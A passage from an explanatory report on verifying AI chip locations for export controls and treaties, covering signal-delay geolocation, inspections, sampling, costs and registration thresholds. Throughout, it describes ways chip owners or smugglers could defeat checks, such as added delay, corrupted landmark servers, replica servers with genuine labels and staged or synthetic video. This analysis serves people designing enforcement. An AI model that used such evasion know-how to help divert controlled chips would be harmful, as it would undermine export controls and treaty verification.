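|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, Kuala Lumpur | 6 ms | 900 km | 600 km | Yes, at either speed |
| Osaka, Tokyo | 9.33 ms | 1,400 km | 933 km | Only at fibre speed |
| Osaka, Shanghai | 48.48 ms | 7,272 km | 4,848 km | No |
| Hanoi, Hanoi (invented) | 0.8 ms | 120 km | 80 km | Yes, at either speed |

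The assumed signal speed matters because fibre is not the fastest possible link. Osaka and Shanghai are about 1,360 km apart, so a straight link at the full speed of light could carry a message there and back in about 9.1 ms, slightly faster than the reply from Tokyo. A landmark that assumed fibre speed would wrongly place the Shanghai chip within 910 km of Osaka. Nobody is likely to build such a link to hide a few racks of servers. Brass and Aarne note that lasers and radio could in principle be faster than fibre, but that converting the signal at each end takes time and may cancel the gain.

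Fibre speed therefore seems a reasonable working assumption for routine export checks, but the vacuum limit is safer for a treaty between governments with their own satellites and communications networks. A landmark in Tokyo would make the choice unnecessary in this case, because any reply within 7 ms would rule out China at either speed.

### Slow replies

An owner can easily add delay by holding a message for a few milliseconds or sending it on a detour. This makes the circle larger and can make the answer useless, but it cannot make a chip in Shanghai appear to be near Singapore, because a reply from Shanghai cannot arrive that quickly. AI Frontiers suggests that deliberate slowing would probably leave a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole world, and that regulators could treat this as a warning.

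But ordinary networks also add delay. Messages wait in queues when a line is busy, and internet companies send traffic along routes that suit their contracts and equipment. In an example from Brass and Aarne, a message from Moscow to New York went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki before crossing the Atlantic. It travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km.

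They also found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so if the checker assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a reply slower than about 133 ms cannot rule out any location. The checker therefore could not have narrowed down the location of a chip in Seoul that replied to a landmark in Shanghai in the average time.

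Brass and Aarne tested the stricter vacuum limit on real landmark delays and concluded that it might fail to clear chips with truthfully reported locations in more than half of cases. This figure is rough, since it came from what they describe as a moderate amount of experimentation, and it would change with the placement of the landmarks. Chips in a data centre usually share the same outside connection, so they will tend to pass or fail together. A regulator could therefore be unable to clear whole sites, each with thousands of chips.

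Repeating the measurement removes some of the noise. Congestion can only slow a reply, so the quickest of several is the most informative. The unsigned design has each landmark take about 20 measurements and keep the lowest. If 20 replies from Kuala Lumpur averaged 11 ms and the quickest took 6 ms, using the quickest instead of the average would cut the maximum possible distance, calculated at the speed of light in a vacuum, from 1,650 km to 900 km. If the route is always indirect, repetition does not help, and the checker needs a different landmark or a better connection.

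The design would also involve comparing measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip, and asking the internet provider how it routes the site's traffic. If a chip has answered requests from Singapore in 6 ms for months and then starts taking 30 ms, someone may have moved it. The data centre may instead have changed its internet provider, but then its other chips should have slowed by a similar amount. A change of provider would be a much less likely explanation if only one chip in a thousand had slowed.

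### Limits and estimates

Many systems estimate an internet device's location by converting each signal delay to a typical distance, say 700 km for 12 ms, and combining several of these estimates. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) identifies this conversion as the main source of error. It also reports that an adversary able to both add and remove delay could forge a location to within a few tens of kilometres of the chosen place.

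Brass and Aarne cite an experiment in which added delay alone shifted the estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. The estimate moves because the system calculates a greater distance from a landmark when the delay is longer. A system that uses delay only to set a maximum distance would not do this.

This is why the narrower aim of ruling out a restricted country is easier to defend. The checker needs only one trustworthy landmark and one sufficiently fast signed reply, and can ignore slow replies. A private fibre line can still mislead a system that assumes ordinary internet speeds, because it avoids the public internet's queues and detours and so may make a chip look closer than others at the same distance. A limit based on the speed of light in fibre avoids this problem because it already allows for a perfect fibre line.

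None of these calculations protects against someone who controls a landmark server and changes the recorded times to make a distant chip look near. Brass and Aarne report research in which an adversary who manipulated a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. A system that relies on the single fastest reply is more vulnerable in one respect, because one corrupted server could clear a chip by itself. Requiring fast replies to two or three independent landmarks would reduce that risk, but it would also leave uncleared more chips whose declared locations are true.

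The method also works only if the identity key stays with the chip, since a landmark measures the distance to whatever holds the key. The hardware fingerprints that Tee and Happel tested would avoid this weakness, but their run time could vary by no more than a few milliseconds.

### Placing and calibrating landmarks

The delay measured from a landmark can show that a chip is outside restricted territory only if the nearest such territory lies outside the circle calculated from that delay. Even with straight fibre and no processing time, a distance limit based on light's speed in a vacuum is 1.5 times the chip's true distance, because light travels 1.5 times as fast in a vacuum as in fibre. In Brass and Aarne's Tokyo case, the limit was 3.5 times the true distance of about 400 km.

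Suppose a landmark for a chip in Hanoi stood on the far side of the city, directly away from the Chinese border. By these ratios, it could be up to about 270 km from the chip and still rule out China if the fibre were perfect. With a connection like the one between Tokyo and Osaka, it would have to be within about 55 km. For a chip in São Paulo, a landmark could be on the other side of Brazil and still rule out China.

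Brass and Aarne therefore suggest several landmarks each for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia, a single landmark might cover one large city or a small region. They estimate that several dozen landmarks at most would be enough worldwide for export controls. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers. Both figures could be reasonable, because ruling out a distant country takes fewer landmarks than checking whether a chip is in its declared city.

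The unsigned design calls for especially dense coverage in Taiwan, which faces China across a narrow strait, and South Korea, which borders North Korea. It also recommends data centres with direct connections to the internet providers that chip owners use. Some cloud companies carry traffic over their own private networks first, which can add distance and delay. Where local infrastructure is poor, a message between two buildings in the same country may travel through another country.

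A landmark inside China could provide positive evidence that a chip is there. If a server in Shanghai received a signed reply in 2 ms, the chip would be within 300 km of Shanghai. But local authorities could physically access the server, so a regulator would have less reason to trust its measurements than those from servers in Osaka or Singapore.

Calibration can make the circles smaller. Landmarks ping one another and compare the delays with the known distances between them. In the unsigned design, the checker uses these measurements to draw a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay, with about 95 per cent of the observed pairs falling below it. For example, if almost no 6 ms connections in a region covered more than 450 km, she could use a limit of 450 km instead of the physical limit of 900 km. She would have to recalibrate regularly, because companies lay new cables and change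 their routes.

Unlike the physical limit, a calibrated limit can exclude a chip's true position. About one pair in twenty was farther apart than the curve allows, and if chips behaved the same way, each circle would have about a 5 per cent chance of excluding the chip's position. With four landmarks and independent errors, the chance that at least one circle did so would be roughly 19 per cent. The errors would not be fully independent in practice, so this figure is only a rough guide. Calibrated limits are useful for deciding which sites to look at again, but a regulator who wants to state flatly that a chip is not in China should use the physical limit.

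### Offline sites and chips in transit

The method works only while a chip has power and can reach a landmark. Many data centres block incoming pings for ordinary security reasons, so the owner has to let the landmarks' pings through the firewall. Under the unsigned design, owners in participating countries would have to make sure their chips answer regularly.

Some sites have no outside connection, usually because the work is secret or the operator is worried about hackers. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, proposes periodic on-site audits for these data centres. An official could also carry a trusted timing device into the building, but she would already know where the chips were, so it would be more useful to check whether they were the right ones.

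Signal delay also can't locate chips in transit or storage, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out, and that is when smugglers often divert them. A chip that went straight from a Malaysian warehouse to Shenzhen would never have answered a landmark from Malaysia. The checker couldn't distinguish it from a chip still waiting to be installed, because neither would respond.

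A deadline for the first reply would help to separate honest buyers from smugglers. A short deadline would also flag honest buyers, whose servers can sit in boxes for weeks or months according to Nvidia, but a long one would give a smuggler months to move the chips and close the shell company.

A successful check also shows only where a chip was when it replied. The owner could switch it off and put it on a plane that evening. With weekly checks, officials would learn that something had changed only at the next check, when the chip failed to reply or replied from too far away. That may be too late to recover the chip, but it is probably early enough to stop the same buyer from getting another shipment. Stopping the shipment matters more than recovering the chip if the buyer has 200 chips now and wants 10,000 next year.

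### Tests so far

The best-known test on an AI chip used Nvidia H100s. According to Transformer, it succeeded, using servers from Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centres, as landmarks. This suggests that a regulator could rent landmarks instead of building them. However, Transformer gives no accuracy figure, and Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". The test shows that an existing chip can take part in such an exchange, but it doesn't establish how often the method would clear a chip that is where its owner says it is, or catch one that someone had moved.

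Nvidia has built its own version, which estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the company had demonstrated the software privately before release. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* adds that it can indicate which country a chip is in about as accurately as other internet-based services. That comparison is too vague to settle the Hanoi case. The location function is now part of Fleet Intelligence. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, that software collects network delay measurements on the customer's servers and signs them with the chip's certificate. The signature shows which chip sent a measurement, but the measurement could still be false if the owner can alter it before the chip signs it.

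Much better numbers exist for ordinary internet devices. The unsigned design cites a European study that located devices to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 nodes, and an American study that achieved similar precision with 450 landmarks. Brass and Aarne cite a method with a median error below 10 km where landmarks were plentiful and well placed. These studies support the basic idea, but half of the results have larger errors than the median. An error of 100 km would hardly matter in Kuala Lumpur, but it would matter in Hanoi because it is most of the distance to the border.

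No independent large-scale test on AI chips appears to have been published. Such a test would need chips at known sites in many countries, including some near restricted borders and some with poor connections. It would have to report how many chips passed the landmark check when they were where their owners said, and how many passed after a team had moved them and tried to hide the move. The European and American studies measured neither number for AI chips.

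This helps explain why experts disagree about how soon the method could be ready. Avellar and Grunewald include it among measures the United States could introduce in about a year, and rate its likely effectiveness as high. Scher and Thiergart, who are considering a treaty between governments, expect it to take two to four years and call its precision relatively low. The shorter timetable seems plausible for a chip in Malaysia and a smuggler with ordinary resources, but much too optimistic for a chip near the Chinese border or an owner with a government's help.

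## Checking chips on site or by video, and what each method costs

When a chip is boxed, offline or has stopped responding, someone has to inspect it on site or by video.

Avellar and Grunewald describe both procedures for chips under US export controls. BIS officers could do the checks, or BIS could accredit private auditors, although no accreditation system exists yet.

### A visit from start to finish

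Suppose a register lists 10,000 chips at a data centre in Johor. Before inspectors visit, the company sends them its export licence, its statement of what the chips are for, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and its shipping and receiving logs. It also names the employees who will show the inspectors round.

The inspectors need an independent record to compare with that inventory, and BIS does not have a good one. Licence applications and export filings show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, but not how many are in the building now. US record-keeping rules generally do not require companies to keep inventory logs. The exception is the Data Center Validated End Users, data centres that BIS has approved in advance to receive chips. They must keep logs and report twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending that duty to others. Even without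 a full record, a visit can expose crude fraud. An inspector who knows only that a company bought roughly 10,000 chips will notice if its building has room for only 1,000.

Asking for documents just before a visit also warns a dishonest owner. If companies filed them every six months, BIS could pick a site without alerting its owner. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had to give 24 hours' notice under its older agreements but two hours or less under its newer ones. BIS would find it hard to match that abroad, where it also needs the host government's consent.

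On arrival, the inspectors check the identity of the people who meet them, because in the Super Micro case one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection.

The inspectors then count the chips, draw a random sample of serial numbers and ask to see each chip in the sample. They compare the serial number on each chip with the one reported to BIS and the one in the data centre's inventory database. They photograph the machines, with the time and place recorded in each image, and save screenshots of the matching inventory entries. The photographs and screenshots go into a BIS database for the next inspectors to use.

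The final report lists the chips that the inspectors verified, any discrepancies, and the company's explanations and proposed corrections. If a missing chip is away for repair, the company can produce the repair order and correct the chip's entry, and inspectors can confirm on a later visit that the chip came back. If nobody can explain a discrepancy, the inspectors can recommend further investigation. BIS can use the report when the company asks to renew its licence.

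### How many chips to check

At five minutes each, checking all 10,000 chips would take more than 800 hours. Checking a random sample takes far less time and still has a good chance of detecting a large loss.

If a share *q* of the declared chips is missing, a chip drawn at random is present with probability 1 − *q*. The chance that all *n* chips in a sample are present is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one gap is:

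1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

For that chance to reach 95 per cent, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*). If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, inspectors must check 59, which takes about 5 hours at five minutes each. If 1 per cent are missing, they must check 299, which takes about 25 hours. Baker uses the same formula, multiplied by the number of times a year inspectors repeat the check.

Unless a site is small, its size barely affects the sample needed to detect a given percentage loss. A sample of 299 chips has about the same chance of exposing a 1 per cent loss among 100,000 chips as among 10,000. But 1 per cent of 100,000 is 1,000 chips, which is a serious loss. For a 95 per cent chance of detecting that 100 chips were missing from a site that large, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000.

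A clean sample does not prove that every chip is there. A site missing 1 per cent of its chips would pass a check of 59 chips about 55 per cent of the time. Five visits, each checking a new sample of 59, would have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss.

Finding chips missing from the sample also leaves inspectors unsure how many are missing from the whole site. If 2 of the 59 chips are missing, the best estimate is that about 3 per cent of the site's chips are gone, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 12 per cent, or 40 to 1,200 chips in Johor. The inspectors would then have good reason to enlarge the sample or count every chip.

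The inspectors also have to spread the sample across servers, because smugglers often move whole servers. If 5 per cent of the servers are missing, checking one chip in each of 59 randomly chosen servers gives a 95 per cent chance that the sample includes a missing server. Checking all eight chips in each of eight servers covers 64 chips with much less walking, but lowers that chance to 34 per cent.

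This arithmetic holds only if the owner cannot influence or predict which chips are checked. If the owner picks the 59 chips, he will pick ones that are there, and the chance of finding one missing falls to zero. Checking the racks nearest the door every year creates much the same problem, because the owner can keep those racks full. Sending the list of serial numbers a day early would give the owner time to fetch the chips or print the labels. It is safest to have a computer draw the numbers after the inspectors have arrived.

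The numbers must also come from the register, because an inspector who picks machines at random from the racks can't pick one that is missing.

### Hidden rooms and moving chips

Sampling from the register, by contrast, cannot reveal a chip that nobody registered. To find these chips, inspectors have to start from the machines on the racks and look up their numbers in the register. For export controls, an unregistered chip may be one that somebody diverted from another owner. Under a treaty, many unregistered chips would mean that a country had more computing power than it had declared.

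Baker adapts several checks from nuclear arms control to find hidden chips. Inspectors would look around rooms that supposedly contain no chips, use equipment that can detect them, and perhaps leave cameras behind. They would also compare the building with its declared layout to find secret rooms. Between visits, cameras, microphones and satellites could pick up signs of construction.

An owner might also hide chips during the visit by moving them from a room the inspectors have not reached to one they have already checked. Baker proposes posting inspectors at the exits to examine anything leaving an unchecked room or the site. This also helps against an owner who shows the same chips twice. For example, an owner with 600 chips and two halls that should hold 500 each could show 500 in the first hall, then move 400 of them to join the other 100 in the second. It would be hard to move that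 many heavy servers unnoticed, but easy to move their labels. Recording each chip's cryptographic reply would reveal the duplication, because 400 keys would appear twice.

A warehouse operator can give a simpler excuse and say that the chips on the inspectors' list shipped the day before. Baker suggests requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum period after they arrive, so that any chip listed in the register as newly delivered should still be there.

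Inspectors can roughly check the number of chips against the site's electricity use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a data centre's energy consumption to estimate how much computing it does, but warns that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. If each busy chip draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a site with 1,000 busy chips should use about 1.3 megawatts. If the site uses 2.6 megawatts, the inspectors should look for undeclared chips in another room. If it uses almost nothing, the chips may be idle or fake.

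None of these checks helps if inspectors go to the wrong building. In the 1980s the IAEA concentrated on facilities governments had declared and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Baker examined four states where the IAEA later investigated undeclared facilities, and found that in three of them, Syria, North Korea and Iran, it had learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. Similarly, inspectors in Johor can establish that 500 chips are missing, but they are unlikely to learn there that the chips are in Shenzhen.

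### Servers that only look real

Checking a sample of labels won't expose dummy servers with genuine labels, like those alleged in the Super Micro case. Suppose an owner has sold 5 per cent of his chips and replaced each with a replica bearing the right serial number. Inspectors who check 59 labels have a 95 per cent chance of examining at least one replica, but they will record the missing chip as present. Checking 299 labels would take longer and give the same false result.

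Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking labels for signs of tampering and testing whether the equipment works. A patient forger could pass the label check. Testing the equipment is better, but a working server may still contain cheaper chips than its label claims. They therefore suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation as confirmation. Attestation takes more time because each sampled chip has to be running.

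The inspector should also make sure that the reply comes from the machine in front of her, because a replica could forward her challenge to the real server. She can plug her own laptop directly into that machine, unplug its other network cables and send the challenge again. If the chip still answers correctly, it is very probably inside the case.

Servers are harder to test in a warehouse, because one with eight advanced AI chips can draw around 10 kilowatts at full load, more than an ordinary wall socket supplies, and may need special cooling. The inspectors could choose boxes at random and have those servers taken to a data centre, with an inspector travelling alongside. If 5 per cent of the boxes held replicas, the inspectors would need to test 59 servers for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But in the alleged Super Micro scheme, thousands of servers were replicas. If half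 of the boxes in a warehouse held replicas, testing five would give a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one.

### Inspection by video

A live video walkthrough follows much the same order as a visit, except that a data centre employee carries the camera and a remote auditor tells him where to go. He shows her the outside of the building, the server rooms, the rack labels and the serial numbers. She chooses racks as they go, may ask him to open a server, and compares what she sees with the records.

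One way to cheat is to replace the camera's picture with a synthetic one. Software can now generate convincing video in real time, so a video tour of a full server room proves little. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the auditor give unpredictable instructions, such as to hold up a code she has just read out. They also want the camera to sign its video with a key stored in its hardware, and to record the time and location. They accept that these measures make forgery harder but not impossible.

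Staging a video tour is cheaper than generating synthetic video and may be harder to detect. The camera and the employee can be real while the servers are replicas, or the whole tour can take place in the wrong country. Asking the employee to hold up a code doesn't confirm the location, because an employee in Shenzhen can do it as quickly as one in Johor. The camera's location record isn't proof either, because someone can feed the camera false satellite signals, whereas an inspector who travels to the site knows which building she has entered.

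The auditor could make staging harder by checking the video against the chips' replies over the network. She might tell the employee to switch off a particular rack, then see whether the chips listed there stop replying. An accomplice listening to the call could switch off the real rack in Shenzhen at the same moment, so before the shutdown she would also need to measure how long the chips take to reply.

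The IAEA keeps fixed cameras in tamper-indicating cases at nuclear sites, and United Nations inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. For AI chips, Avellar and Grunewald would place each camera within view of another, so that anyone who interfered with one would appear on the other's recording. Laser scanners could also detect movement around the racks, so a forger would have to deceive a second system.

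Such cameras make most sense after a visit, when inspectors have confirmed that the chips are real and the cameras only have to show that nobody has removed the chips. But the IAEA's own cameras are not for sale. Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial model with secure hardware and digital certificates, but they could not confirm that it records time and location the way they want.

Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video as moderately effective. *Tracking AI Chips*, a study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is less favourable. According to Tavenner's (2026) interview with Feldgoise, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, the CSET researchers judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria, and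 video fell short on security. The two assessments are closer than they look, because Avellar and Grunewald recommend video as one layer among several, whereas CSET was deciding which methods BIS should accept from companies as sufficient.

### Making the chip travel instead

An inspector can avoid travelling by having owners send randomly chosen chips to a US government office, as Fist and Grunewald proposed in 2023. Avellar and Grunewald would give owners 24 to 48 hours to send the chips by an established courier.

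This would disturb honest owners less than it seems, because data centres already replace chips that fail. A study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois, found that staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare while it examined the original.

That replacement rate also matters for catching false reports of failure. If it holds elsewhere, a site with 1,000 chips would replace four or five a year, and an owner who reported 50 dead chips would look suspicious. At the 5 per cent failure rate that Fist and Grunewald assumed in 2023, however, 50 would be normal. Data from one research centre cannot settle which rate is typical, so BIS should collect failure figures from large operators before deciding what counts as unusual.

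Experts disagree about how secure mail-in inspections are. Avellar and Grunewald rate them as highly effective, while the CSET study finds them not secure enough. A flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler with a cooperative customer could carry one chip back and post it from the right country within the 48-hour deadline. Doing this for 59 chips at once would be much harder, and each one would have to pass through customs or avoid it. Large requests therefore seem reasonably safe, but asking for one or two chips proves little about a site near China.

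### Comparing the costs

Avellar and Grunewald take their cost figures for delay-based checks from the 2024 IAPS report by Brass and Aarne. Developing the chips' low-level software would cost less than $1 million, and running the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That range fits the later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers if each costs about $25,000 a year. Spread over a million chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year. Nobody has yet run such a system at that scale, and the estimates leave out the cost of investigating chips that fail the check.

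The random inspections that Fist and Grunewald proposed would cost about $11 million a year, close to the top of the cost range for landmarks. They would cover only a sample of chips, while landmarks could check every connected chip.

| | On-site visit | Live video walkthrough | Delay-based check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Travel and inspectors' time | Auditors' time and suitable cameras | Landmark servers |
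| Speed | Days or longer, with travel and permission | Hours, once the company is ready | Almost immediate for an installed chip |
| Coverage | A sample, including boxed and offline chips | A sample, wherever a camera can connect | Every chip with power and a connection |
| Staff | Inspectors on site, with company guides | An auditor at a desk and an employee with a camera | A small technical team, plus people to follow up failures |

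Data-centre owners also lose money if inspectors take chips out of use. Baker assumes, deliberately on the high side, that examining one chip stops 100 chips from working for a day. Examining a sample of 59 could then take up 5,900 chip-days, which would lose the owner about $283,000 if each chip earns $2 an hour. Most visits should cost far less, because reading a label costs almost nothing by comparison and a chip can sign a challenge without leaving its server. The high figure applies when inspectors have to remove chips and look for tampering.

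Baker also estimated that, under a treaty covering very large amounts of AI computing, interruptions would cost at most about 0.006 per cent of world output, compared with 0.002 per cent for the IAEA's nuclear inspections. He calls these calculations extremely rough, but they suggest that governments have accepted burdens of a similar order before, though for nuclear weapons, which most of them feared more than they now fear AI.

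CSET's comparison concerns export controls more directly. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any of the scenarios.

A result that holds in every scenario probably doesn't depend on one lucky choice of numbers. But simulations can test only the assumptions that the researchers varied, and no large independent trial has yet measured how often delay-based checks catch real diversion. The result also concerns value for money across all chips. In a warehouse full of unopened boxes, a delay-based check would find nothing, despite its low cost. CSET's *export controls* page therefore recommends combining delay-based checks with a small number of physical inspections.

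That combination seems right for most exports. Delay-based checks can clear most installed chips, and officials can save visits for sites that fail and chips that have never been connected. Video is best for cases between the two, such as when a site that has passed a visit stops replying and an auditor wants to know that afternoon whether the racks are still there.

### How many visits BIS can make

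BIS cannot visit everyone. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still be less than it needs. The money would have to pay for all of BIS's work, including decisions on licence applications, so only part could go to inspections.

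BIS looks for diversion through end-use checks abroad, trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and companies' reports of their own violations. The officers who do the end-use checks may have to check machine tools or aircraft parts as well as chips.

The November 2026 rule probably gives BIS more declared destinations to check, because it adds licence requirements. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which monitors arms exports, makes such checks before licensing, before shipment and after arrival. If BIS did the same for AI chips, it would need up to three checks per sale.

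Estimates that Baker collected in 2023 put the number of large data centres worldwide at between 100 and 1,000, not all of them with advanced AI chips. BIS would need roughly 50 full-time inspectors to visit 1,000 sites once a year, if each visit took two inspectors five days, including travel (10,000 working days in total, at 200 days per inspector). The IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year, so 1,000 visits would not be extraordinary for an agency built to make them.

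Small sites are a bigger problem than large data centres because there are far more of them. A shell company can rent part of another company's data centre or a few hundred square metres of warehouse. Private auditors could reach more of these sites, and under the Chip Security Act, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes it, companies rather than the government would have to prove where their chips are. But an auditor who depends on the chip owner for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, so BIS would still need enough inspectors of its own to repeat some audits unannounced.

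## Which chips are covered and what triggers a closer check

An agency that can visit only a small share of data centres has to settle three things in advance: how fast a chip must be for the rules to cover it, how many chips an owner can have before having to declare them, and what evidence justifies a closer look. People call each of these "the threshold", although a chip can be above one and below another. Suppose a company in Malaysia owns 12 H100s. Each chip is fast enough to fall under US export controls, but one draft treaty would not require the company to declare so few. If location checks show that all 12 are in Malaysia, officials have no particular reason to visit.

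### How fast a chip must be

US export rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use the same measure in a draft treaty that would halt work towards AI much more capable than humans. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

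MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second. The formula doubles it because each step is two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so including the bit length gives a chip a similar score whichever speed its maker advertises.

An H100 can do about 494.5 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824.

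The main limits, set by the US Bureau of Industry and Security in October 2023, cover data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. They also cover those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a buyer could get round the controls by combining many small, fast chips. The H100 has more than three times the 4,800 threshold, and its area of 814 square millimetres gives it a density of about 19. Lower limits apply to some slower data-centre chips.

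Rules based on speed alone would soon cover ordinary consumers' chips. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the same computing power as 33 H100s. That is a TPP of about 5,200 each, already above 4,800. Scher and Thiergart note that the US criteria also include whether the maker markets a chip for data centres. A treaty without a similar test might require registration of people's gaming computers.

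A chip above the limit may still be in China lawfully. In January 2026 BIS began considering applications to send some older AI chips there case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* lists the conditions, which include screening customers and having an independent laboratory test the chips. A fast reply from Shanghai is therefore evidence of diversion only if no licence allows that chip to be there, so the checker needs the licence records as well as the chip register.

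### How many chips an owner must register

The draft treaty would require governments to put every "covered chip cluster" in a declared, monitored facility and update a register of these clusters at least every 90 days. A cluster is covered if it has more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, so they are not covered, but three in the same building are. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if they work together over a network, or if the connection between them is faster than 25 gigabits a second.

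Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s mainly because of how long a banned training run would take. Their draft requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs, and bans most runs above 10²⁴. Using 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. An owner below the limit could therefore do a smaller run that requires approval without being noticed, but a banned run would be impractically slow. The limit also spares hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

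Scher and Thiergart suggested a much higher figure in 2024. They would consider registering any data centre that uses more than 1 megawatt (MW) of power, enough for about 1,000 H100s. This register would list buildings, including some without AI chips, because an owner could convert those buildings later. Their separate register of AI chips has no stated minimum.

The two figures therefore serve different purposes, and using the 1 MW limit for AI chips would leave a large gap in the 2025 draft. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 undeclared H100s could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 12 days.

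The AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier US rule, also used a quantity limit. BIS issued it in January 2025 and rescinded it in May, citing harm to American innovation and to relations with partner countries. The rule would have let a buyer in most countries receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. Because the limit applied to each buyer, a smuggler would have had a reason to set up several companies.

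| Rule or proposal | Quantity limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty on superintelligence (2025) | 16 H100s in a cluster | The government declares the cluster and inspectors monitor it |
| CNAS draft rule (2025) | 100 chips transferred in three months | The owner reports the transfers |
| BIS remote-access rule (November 2026) | About 750 H100s serving a company based in China or certain other countries | The exporter needs a licence |
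| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | 1 MW, or about 1,000 H100s | The operator registers the data centre |
| AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded in 2025) | About 1,700 H100s per buyer each year | The exporter would have needed a licence |

### What a lower limit costs

Lowering the limit makes it harder to hide a large project by splitting it across sites. To keep 100,000 H100s below a limit of 1,000 per site, a government would need at least 100 sites. With a limit of 16, it would need at least 6,250. The limit matters because developers are getting better at training one model across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run spread over 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. Even if this cost 30 per cent more than using one site, they think a government intent on cheating could easily afford it.

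But a limit works only if somebody can find the owners who ignore it. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) likewise reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may miss smaller ones.

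Koopmanschap and Barten divide treaty enforcement into three tasks: watching declared chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They argue that the search for hidden chips would fail first as the limit fell. A room with 16 chips looks like any other room, while inspectors can watch 16 declared chips in much the same way as 16,000.

Even large sites are hard to map from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large, visible sites. A regulator could therefore probably find most of the owners who should register much sooner than it could confirm where their chips are.

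Nobody knows exactly how many buildings a 1 MW limit would cover. *Compute at Scale* (2023) estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide had at least 10 MW of capacity, and 10,000 to 30,000 had at least 0.1 MW. The number above 1 MW must lie between these two estimates. Probably only a small fraction of even the large sites held many AI chips. A cluster of 16 H100s uses about 0.016 MW, so many places that could hold one are too small to appear in these estimates.

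The limit also has to fall as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 1,000 H100s would have to fall to about 12 after four years to prevent the same capability. Their draft would restrict research into more efficient training partly for this reason.

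They also allow the limit to be cut from 16 to 8 H100-equivalents. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis that found developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations used in two leading AI models. But Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small, so a limit of 8 would depend heavily on honest declarations, sales records and informers.

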